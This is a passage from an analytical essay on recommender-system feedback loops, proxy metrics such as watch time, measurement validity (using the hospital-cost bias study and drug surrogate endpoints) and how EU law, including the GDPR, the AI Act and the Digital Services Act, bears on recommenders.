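Early evidence about these loops came from simulations. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2018), Allison Chaney, Brandon Stewart and Barbara Engelhardt simulated viewers whose tastes never changed. Recommenders that kept retraining on the behaviour they had influenced made viewers' choices more alike without making the viewers better off. The simulation shows how behaviour can converge while preferences stay the same, but it can't show whether real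 people's preferences would change too.

Chaney and Stewart later joined a team that tested whether recommendations change political opinions. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. The team built a video site that looked like YouTube and altered its recommendations to imitate the feared "filter bubble", which keeps people among views they already hold, and "rabbit hole", which leads them to increasingly extreme material. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes and then answered surveys about their views, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. The team detected no polarising effect from more partisan recommendations.

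On YouTube, partisan viewers get partisan recommendations partly because they are partisan, so a researcher who finds the two together can't tell which caused the other. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by controlling the recommendations. But 23 minutes is a short time to change a political opinion, and the result is weak evidence of what a year of such recommendations would do.

Another team studied longer viewing histories with automated accounts that copied a real user's history and then followed YouTube's recommendations by fixed rules. The researchers could then compare what the recommender offered with what the person went on to watch. The Brighter Side of News' *YouTube’s algorithm isn’t radicalizing people, study finds* reports that the bots consumed less partisan content on average than the matching users. The researchers also tested how quickly an earlier interest stopped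 affecting recommendations. Sidebar recommendations became more moderate after about 30 videos, while the home page changed more slowly. *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024) quotes co-author Manoel Ribeiro, who concluded that someone who followed the algorithm at random would probably see less radical content than they usually do. This is good evidence against the idea that the recommender alone draws people to partisan content. However, a bot has no opinions to change, and the real user's tastes may already reflect years of recommendations.

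In *YouTube’s Filter Bubble Problem is Worse for Fox News Viewers*, the Tech Transparency Project, a campaign group, reported a stronger feedback loop. Over hundreds of clicks and views, YouTube gave testers who watched Fox News or MSNBC more videos with the same political slant. This is compatible with the findings from the bots, because a feed can match a viewer's politics and still be less partisan than what she would choose herself. The result is evidence about what YouTube offers, not about what people come to believe.

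Longer experiments on other platforms have had mixed results. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for more than 23,000 users during the 2020 American election, and found no measurable effect on polarisation or belief in false claims. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025), however, shifted people's feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale by changing how many hostile partisan posts they saw on X for ten days. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) report a seven-week experiment from 2023 in which users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on some issues. Switching the other way had no comparable effect, apparently because people kept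 following the activist accounts that the algorithm had shown them.

Small average effects can matter on a very large platform. In *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*, Paul quotes researchers who warn that even low levels of amplification could do damage across YouTube's user base, which he puts at about 247 million Americans. If recommendations radicalised one user in a thousand, that would be 247,000 people. An experiment with 9,000 participants would include about nine such users, too few to noticeably change the average.

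### Are echo chambers inevitable?

Hildebrandt begins her paper by claiming that collaborative filtering "inevitably" creates feedback loops, echo chambers and filter bubbles, because nobody can train an algorithm on future data. She is nearly right about feedback loops. A service that both learns from and influences what people watch will have one unless its engineers correct for that influence or collect some data in another way.

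This does not imply that echo chambers will form. Weather forecasters can't train on future data either, and that doesn't make the weather more repetitive. A loop can also increase variety, as it does in the worked example for a page that starts with 90 per cent quiz shows. Collaborative filtering can broaden someone's viewing by suggesting things she would not have found herself. Whether it does depends on the catalogue, how strongly people respond to placement and how often the service tries something new.

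The experiments also count against "inevitably", but less directly than they may seem to, because most of them measured political opinions, while Hildebrandt is at least as concerned with what people are offered and what they come to like. A music service could steer a listener toward an ever smaller set of songs without changing her political views. The evidence supports the weaker claim that recommenders can narrow what people see and sometimes change their views, by amounts that differ between platforms.

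### People who sense their profile

Hildebrandt also believes that people anticipate how others anticipate them. When they sense that a system has put them in a category, they adjust what they expect and do, often without any plan. She calls this adaptive anticipation, and it can happen even when people guess wrong about the system. If Ruth believes that watching one crime film will make a streaming service show her twenty more, she may avoid the film even though the service would have shown her only two. Her record then understates her interest in crime films. Hildebrandt distinguishes adaptive anticipation from gaming the system because people who do it aren't trying to deceive anyone.

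In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Sarah Cen and colleagues found evidence that people change their behaviour according to what they think an algorithm measures. About 750 people used a music player the researchers had built. Participants who were told that its algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as often as those who were told it relied mainly on listening time. Nearly half of all participants said they adapted their behaviour to algorithms in ordinary life, and some said they ignored things they liked so that they wouldn't get too much of them.

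This supports Hildebrandt's view that a click is partly a response to being measured. But these people were mostly trying to teach the system what they wanted, so their adaptation might make some signals more informative. The adaptation also had a regular pattern, which engineers could learn to predict.

### Captured by the loop or escaping it?

Hildebrandt writes that a feedback loop keeps people in an echo chamber, then adds that they will stop "liking" what the system expected them to like. If people reliably stop, it is hard to see how the loop keeps them there. The two claims can be reconciled if the loop limits what people are offered but not what they want. Ruth's interest moves on to astronomy, for example, but she still clicks on quiz shows because the home page keeps offering them.

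That reading fits less well with Hildebrandt's claim that recommenders also create preferences, since a service that had created Ruth's tastes could easily predict them. Hildebrandt replies that creating, predicting and targeting preferences all at once "will not work in the long run". The coin example suggests that it can work, at least while people's responses stay regular, because influencing an outcome can make it easier to predict.

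People can also resist a recommender and still be predictable. Suppose viewers get bored with whatever fills the page, so that quiz shows receive 0.9 − 0.5s of the clicks when they take up a share s of the page. If quiz shows start with half the page and the service then sets their share to match the latest clicks, the share goes to 0.65, 0.575 and 0.61, and settles at 0.6. The service then predicts the clicks correctly, even though these viewers turn away from whatever it promotes. To escape prediction, they would have to keep changing how they respond, in ways that their past behaviour did not reveal.

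Hardt shows how a company could measure the response from its own retraining. In the original loop, the share of quiz shows rose by 0.05 and then by 0.035. Dividing the second change by the first gives 0.7, the strength of the feedback. For the bored viewers, the same calculation gives −0.5. The method works only if nothing else changes between rounds, such as the release of a new season of a popular quiz. *How Not to Know Ourselves*, an essay reposted by Machine Learning Times (2020), makes the broader point that platform data record how people behave under a platform's influence. A company therefore can't learn from a single feed's logs how people would have behaved under another feed.

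A randomised test could check Hildebrandt's claim about escape. Each month the service would give quiz shows 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the page for different, randomly chosen groups of viewers. Under the original rule, quiz shows would get 41, 55 and 69 per cent of the clicks in these groups. If the same pattern recurred every month, the service could predict how people respond to the page. If the pattern kept changing and earlier months didn't help predict the next one, the test would strongly support the claim.

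To find out whether the feed had changed people's tastes as well as their clicks, the service could then give every group the same varied page. If viewers who had been shown mostly quiz shows kept choosing more of them than the other groups did, the feed would have had a lasting effect, though not necessarily on their tastes. In the X experiment, the lasting effect came partly from accounts that people had followed and never removed.

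## Can a better proxy close the gap?

An engineer at the video service who wanted a better measure than minutes watched would have to test the new measure against something she can't observe. Psychologists and political scientists have long had this problem with concepts such as intelligence and ideology, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) adapts their methods for people who build software.

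Computer scientists mostly test a model by how well it predicts records it has not seen, which assumes that the records are right. Social scientists also ask whether a measure is reliable and whether it is valid. A reliable measure gives similar results when the thing it measures hasn't changed. One formula that rated teachers by changes in their students' test scores gave Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching can hardly have changed that much, so the formula was probably unreliable.

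A measure can also be reliable and wrong, like a bathroom scale that always adds three kilograms. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same framework to language models that judge other systems' output, and links reliability to random errors and validity to systematic ones. Ruth's average viewing time has a systematic error.

For Jacobs and Wallach, construct validity is a matter of degree, and people have to argue for it with several kinds of evidence. They distinguish seven kinds, and a proxy that failed in American hospitals illustrates what each can reveal.

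### Hospital bills as a measure of need

Many American hospitals offer extra help to patients with complex illnesses, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are scarce, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used product using the records of about 43,500 white and 6,100 Black patients at a teaching hospital. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, and the hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3 per cent for the extra help.

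The software did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Patients of either race with the same score went on to cost roughly the same, but the Black patients were more ill. At the cut-off for automatic selection, they had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. This happened because Black patients received about $1,800 less care a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Patients who can't easily get to a doctor have smaller bills, and the software used smaller bills as a sign of less need.

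Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect by simulation. They replaced a healthier white patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, and repeated this until the patients on either side were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The table applies Jacobs and Wallach's seven questions to this proxy. They discuss the case under most of the headings, but the answers on convergent and hypothesis validity extend their argument.

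| Kind of validity | Question | Cost as a measure of need |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Yes, because sick people tend to cost more |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole concept and nothing else? | No, because bills also depend on access to care |
| Convergent | Does it agree with sound measures of the same thing? | Only partly, because it ranks patients differently from a count of illnesses |
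| Discriminant | Does it also pick up something it shouldn't? | Yes, it picks up race |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that it doesn't already use? | Poorly, because patients with equal predicted costs differed in health |
| Hypothesis | Does it fit what people already know about the concept? | No, because it implies less need in a group with worse health |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Fewer Black patients get extra help |

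The proxy passes the easiest test, which may be why hospitals trusted it. Comparing it with a rival product would not have exposed the problem if the rival also predicted costs. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement between two measures with the same flaw gives "a false sense of security".

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same features and changed only the target. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic illnesses. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. A target that combined cost and health reduced that excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

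This is strong evidence that a better proxy can close much of a gap, but counting chronic illnesses may not close all of it. An illness enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so a patient who seldom sees a doctor will still look healthier than she is, and the remaining error probably runs in the same direction as the original. The researchers could compare the software's target with blood tests and diagnoses because hospitals already had them, whereas a video service has no comparable record of what Ruth values.

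*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm* suggests that convenient proxies that seem to work can be an important source of bias in many other settings. Cost seemed to work because it rises with illness. Minutes watched also tend to rise with enjoyment, and engineers often cite such a correlation as evidence that a proxy is sound.

### Why correlation is not enough

Suppose each video has a quality, q, and a pull, p, which is its power to keep people watching whether or not they like it. Across the catalogue, quality and pull are independent, and each has a variance of 1. Then let

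watch time = q + p

value to the viewer = q − 0.5p

Quality raises both watch time and value, while pull raises watch time but lowers value. Watch time and value have a covariance of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and variances of 2 and 1.25, so their correlation is 0.5/√2.5, or about 0.32.

A correlation of 0.32 is weak, but it is of some use to an engineer who only chooses among existing videos. If q and p follow bell curves, videos with watch times two units above average are worth half a unit more than average to viewers. Watch time becomes misleading when somebody changes the videos. If uploaders add a cliffhanger to every video, raising pull by one unit, watch time rises by one unit and value falls by half a unit. The correlation will still be 0.32, because every video has changed by the same amount.

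A higher correlation would not have protected her. If pull had a standard deviation of only 0.1 across the catalogue, watch time and value would have a correlation of 0.99, but a unit of extra pull would do the same harm. A correlation describes existing videos, whereas the company needs to know what will happen when it or an uploader changes them, and Goodhart's law describes the result.

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) studies a similar sum as a game between creators, in which engagement is the total of what they invest in quality and what they invest in clickbait. In one of its examples, creators invest nothing in clickbait if the platform rewards only quality. But a real platform can record the total without being able to tell how much of it came from each.

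Medicine has dealt with this problem for decades. A drug trial that waits for deaths may take years, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint, a quicker measure that they expect to stand in for survival. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so they gave many of these patients drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two such drugs, encainide and flecainide, on patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already reduced. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

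The surrogate, an irregular heartbeat, had predicted death accurately among untreated patients. The drugs corrected the heartbeat but also raised the risk of death in another way. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter standard, which roughly requires the surrogate to capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. Some surrogates come close enough to this standard to be useful. Trials of several kinds of drugs have found that lowering blood pressure prevents strokes, so doctors have good reason to rely on blood pressure when they assess another drug of those kinds. They have less reason to rely on it when a drug works in a new way.

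A video service could do the same. It would need a slower, more trustworthy outcome, such as whether people think a month later that they spent their time well, and many randomised experiments that changed the service in different ways. If changes to the catalogue raised both minutes watched and the later judgement, while changes to automatic play raised only minutes watched, the engineers would know that they could use minutes as a surrogate when testing catalogue changes but not when testing automatic play.

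### Anchoring behaviour to a clear answer

Few people tell a service what they think of each item, but almost everyone leaves records of behaviour. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, use the few opinions people do give to estimate how much their behaviour reveals about what they think. They tested the method on three days of Twitter data about notifications that recommended tweets.

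In their model, every notification has a hidden variable V, which is 1 if the user values it and 0 if not. The system records what she does with the tweet, such as opening it, replying, retweeting or lingering on it, and whether she presses "See less often". The researchers assume that nobody presses that button for a tweet she values. They call this signal the anchor because it ties the hidden variable to something observable. The company can then rank tweets by the probability that V is 1, given everything the user did.

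A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the anchor works. Suppose people press the button for 2 per cent of the notifications they don't value and for none that they do. If they press it for 0.2 per cent of the tweets they retweet, then a tenth of those tweets were unwanted, and a retweet means a 90 per cent chance of value. In general,

chance of value after a behaviour = 1 − (button rate after that behaviour) / (button rate for unwanted tweets)

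Clicks need a correction because people often have to open a tweet to discover that they don't want it, which makes them more likely to press the button after a click. Suppose they press it after 1.4 per cent of clicks. Dividing by 2 per cent would imply that a clicked tweet has only a 30 per cent chance of being valued. But if people who have clicked on an unwanted tweet press the button 4 per cent of the time, we should divide by 4 per cent instead, which gives a 65 per cent chance.

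The real model changed in much the same way when Milli and colleagues allowed for this effect. They had set the chance that an average notification was valued at 0.5, and these were some of the model's estimates:

| Behaviour | Chance of value, before the correction | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking on the notification | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watching the video | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Following a link | 0.32 | 0.84 |
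| Replying | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Lingering for over 12 seconds | 0.25 | 0.95 |

The model also learned that a long session is better evidence of value when the notification brought the user into the app than when she was already there. A fixed number of points per behaviour could not capture that difference. This method improves on Facebook's thirty points for a comment because the company has to state what it means by value and can calculate the weights from that definition.

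The statement is still open to dispute. The researchers added the correction after finding that most behaviour seemed to make it less likely that a person valued a tweet, so the more sensible order it produced is weak evidence for the model. They also had to estimate how people behave towards tweets they value. To do this, they assumed that randomly chosen notifications were never valuable and that half of those chosen by the algorithm were, a method they call heuristic.

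The estimate for replies is especially suspect because replies matched people's stated values poorly in the later study of X. Someone who enjoys a quarrel, or can't resist one, doesn't want to press "See less often". The model would then count the quarrel as valuable, because its anchor shows what people ask to avoid much better than it shows what does them good. A positive anchor has problems too. The researchers rejected the "favourite" button because people also use it to bookmark a tweet or to end a conversation.

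Milli and colleagues chose not to report whether engagement rose, arguing that engagement can't be used to judge a measure meant to differ from it. They list better tests, including surveys, interviews about why people press buttons, and counts of users who complain or leave. They tested only whether the model's estimates fit together as expected.

Tests in 2025 and 2026 used people's answers more directly, as in Meta's survey-trained ranking for Reels and the simulated timeline in the Twitter audit. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), Farnaz Jahanbakhsh and colleagues gave people controls to choose which values their feeds favoured. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, participants produced feeds that matched their own values more closely than the engagement ranking did.

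Of these, the Reels trial comes nearest to the medical standard, because Meta randomised the ranking. But as in the experiments with value controls, the feeds were evaluated largely using the same kind of answers that had shaped them. The improvements may still be real, but these results don't show whether they would extend to an outcome that nobody had optimised. In the heart trial, the improvement did not.

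### Can correction keep up with adaptation?

Jonathan Stray, who studies how recommenders affect social conflict, thinks companies can make progress with better metrics if they keep checking the results. *Recommender Systems for Good (RS4Good)* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one design he discusses, a "bridging" recommender that favours posts endorsed by people who have disagreed in the past. Suppose one post has 100 approvals, all from the left, and another has 60, half from each side. A system that counts all approvals ranks the first post higher, but one that counts only approvals from the less enthusiastic side scores them 0 and 30 and ranks the second higher.

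Stray's *Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize* (2021) notes that nobody had tested recommending more diverse content at scale, and that showing people the other side can make polarisation worse. Stray therefore wants platforms to keep measuring polarisation, for example with the "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their warmth towards a political party from 0 to 100. The results could help a platform assess new features and might eventually serve as a target.

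In *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, Hildebrandt cites this paper when she warns that better metrics "may instead exacerbate rather than solve the problem". She argues that even a precise metric will always lag behind because people anticipate and adapt.

Hildebrandt and Stray agree on more than this exchange suggests. Hildebrandt accepts that better proxies can reduce the problem, provided whoever selects them pays attention to economic incentives and gives up behaviourist assumptions. Stray's *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (2020) proposes a process that starts by involving the affected community and ends by evaluating results and adapting. Neither thinks an engineer could find the right formula and leave it running. They disagree about whether repeated correction can keep up with how people adapt once a company optimises the metric.

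Suppose the gap between a metric and what people value grows by 4 points every quarter as viewers and uploaders adapt, and the company ends each quarter by revising the metric, which halves the gap. Starting from zero, the gap after each revision is 2, 3, then 3.5 points, and it levels off at 4. Without revisions, it would reach 40 after ten quarters. The revised metric always lags, as Hildebrandt says, but by much less than an unrevised one.

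Better metrics would make things worse only if they sped up the adaptation. This could happen if managers trusted the improved metric enough to base bonuses on it. If the gap then grew by 12 points a quarter, the same revisions would hold it at 12 points instead of 4. Something similar happened with teacher ratings. According to Jacobs and Wallach, school districts used the scores to allocate resources and decide who kept their jobs. Schools manipulated their scores, and teachers taught to the test.

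Neither Stray nor Hildebrandt estimates how fast people adapt to a recommender or how fast a company could correct it, and which is faster may differ between services. Ruth, who has no reason to mislead anyone, probably adapts more slowly than uploaders whose income depends on the ranking. Stray is therefore more likely to be right about metrics that rely on viewers' answers to occasional surveys, and Hildebrandt about metrics that rely on some property of the videos that uploaders can imitate.

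Someone must also want to correct the proxy. Facebook had the survey results and internal research, but it took about three years to reduce the value of an angry reaction from five points to zero. Stray's process works only if the company acts on the findings, even when engagement falls. Hildebrandt doubts that companies will do this while their revenue depends on the older metric. Her objection is stronger here because it does not assume that people always escape prediction.

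### Who decides what to measure?

Even an honest company with excellent data would face choices that no test of validity could settle. One example is the dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Its maker replied that Black and white defendants with high scores were equally likely to be rearrested.

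Both sides can be right. Suppose that in one group of 100 defendants, 60 will be rearrested, and the program labels 60 as high risk, 48 of them correctly. In another group of 100, 20 will be rearrested, and it labels 20 as high risk, 16 of them correctly. A high-risk label is correct 80 per cent of the time in both groups. But the program wrongly labels 12 of the 40 people in the first group who are not rearrested, or 30 per cent, and only 4 of 80 in the second, or 5 per cent. Jacobs and Wallach argue that the two sides disagreed about what fairness means, and that expressing such disputes in mathematics hides them from the people with the most at stake.

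"Value" at the video service is contested in the same way. Engineers could measure accurately what Ruth chooses, what she is glad of the next morning or what helps her most, but these are different things. Hildebrandt (2019), in *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self*, would give the people affected a say in that choice. She holds that a person can be computed in many ways, none of which is the person. Ruth's records would support a profile of her as a quiz fan, a tired parent or someone with a neglected interest in rivers. A service built entirely around the first profile makes it harder for her to act on the others, whether or not that profile is accurate.

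Hildebrandt's remedy is "agonistic machine learning", from the Greek word for a contest. She would keep machine learning, but she wants the people a system will affect to help design it and learn how it works, so that they can challenge design choices before it goes into use. At the video service, one team might build a home page from minutes watched, another from next-day ratings and a third from requests viewers make in words. A panel of subscribers could use each version for a month and argue about the results.

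Talking to people can also reveal what a data set lacks. Malik (2020), in *A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning*, borrows an example from Michael Quinn Patton, whose granddaughter's hospital records included her weight, pulse and reflexes but nothing about what her birth meant to the family. Malik recommends combining statistical models with interviews and other qualitative research, but warns that few people are trained in both. The engineers could learn about Ruth's son, the telephone and the radiator by talking to her for an hour, but they would have to go back to the logs to find out how many other accounts have the same problems.

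Even when people help design a system, it still needs a proxy for their judgement if it is to run automatically. For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with a Pittsburgh charity that takes surplus food to organisations that need it. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff chose between pairs of possible deliveries, and the researchers used these choices to model each participant's judgement. For each new donation, the system counted the models' predictions as votes on where the food should go. This let the participants, rather than developers, decide whether distance should count for more than poverty. But each model was based on a limited number of choices and could mispredict what the participant would say in a new case.

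Participation is harder to arrange for a video service than for a food charity, which has a few kinds of participants who can meet in a room. The video service has millions of subscribers, most of whom don't want to discuss its target. Those who volunteer may be unrepresentative, and the company can consult them and then ignore their advice. Participation therefore improves on a better metric only if people can also contest the outcome, and Hildebrandt turns to law to make that possible.

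### What European law now requires

A choice architecture is a way of arranging people's options to encourage certain choices. Hildebrandt applies the phrase to law, which arranges the options of companies. When she wrote in 2022, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) was in force, but the Digital Services Act and the AI Act were still drafts. The EU adopted them in 2022 and 2024, with changes that affect her argument.

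The GDPR requires a company to have a legal ground for using personal data, to state its purposes and to use only the data necessary for them. Hildebrandt thinks this puts pressure on the choice of proxy. If a company says it collects viewing records to find videos Ruth likes, it must be able to explain why it needs them for that. She expects people to agree freely to useful recommendations but not to ones that mainly serve the company. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Ruth can also object to profiling that a company justifies by its own legitimate interests, and the company must stop unless it can show compelling grounds.

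People have stronger rights over fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The EU's Court of Justice had not ruled on this provision when Hildebrandt wrote, but it has since. In December 2023 it decided that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. In February 2025 it held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. These rulings matter greatly to someone refused a loan but probably do little for Ruth, because a row of quiz shows rarely has the kind of significant effect the law requires.

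Ireland's data protection authority supervises many of the largest platforms under the GDPR because their European headquarters are in Ireland. In October 2024 it fined LinkedIn €310 million for analysing users' behaviour and targeting advertisements without a valid legal basis. Such a fine makes behavioural data more expensive to use, but it doesn't show whether the data measure what the company says they measure.

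Hildebrandt hoped for such tests from the AI Act, whose draft required providers of "high-risk" systems to document how they chose their training data, how well the system performed and how people would oversee it. The adopted Act keeps these duties but applies them to few recommenders. It covers, for example, software that targets job advertisements or helps decide who gets into a university. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding the recommenders of the largest social media platforms to the high-risk list, but the final text left them out. The duties do not yet apply even to systems on the list, because the EU has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

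Two other parts of her reading need revising. She thought a spreadsheet used to decide on social security benefits could count as an AI system. The adopted definition requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs, and the Act's preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. She also discussed a ban on subliminal manipulation that causes physical or psychological harm. The final ban, which has applied since February 2025, also covers deliberately deceptive techniques and other significant harm, such as financial loss. It still requires proof that the technique seriously distorted someone's behaviour, so it would be hard to apply to an ordinary home page that keeps people up late.

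The Digital Services Act has turned out to matter most for recommenders. In the draft that Hildebrandt discussed, only very large platforms had to explain how they rank content. The adopted Act exempts only small platforms. All others must state their most important ranking criteria, why some count for more than others, and how users can change them. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, assess the risks their recommenders create, and pay for a yearly independent audit.

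The option without profiling lets people reject a proxy but not choose a better one. It is often a chronological feed, which uses recency as a proxy for relevance. Facebook and Instagram also kept returning users who chose such a feed to the profiled one. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users choose a feed without profiling and stay with it.

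Outsiders need data to check a company's explanation of its ranking. Hildebrandt calls such checking "counter profiling" and recounts how Facebook resisted it. Researchers at New York University found political advertisements missing from Facebook's public archive, and the company closed their accounts. The German group AlgorithmWatch collected data about Instagram's feed from volunteers through a browser plug-in. It stopped in 2021 after what it described as a threat of legal action. The adopted Act gives approved researchers a right to request internal data from very large platforms. It also lets researchers at non-profit groups study publicly accessible data, which meets part of what AlgorithmWatch had asked for.

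The European Commission supervises the very large platforms and can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover. It issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. In January 2026 it widened an investigation of X's recommender to cover the switch to a system based on Grok. In February it reached the preliminary view, which TikTok can contest, that the app's endless scrolling, automatic play and highly personalised recommender made it addictive, in breach of the Act. The Commission said that TikTok would need to change the basic design of its service, including the recommender, but did not say what the recommender should maximise instead.
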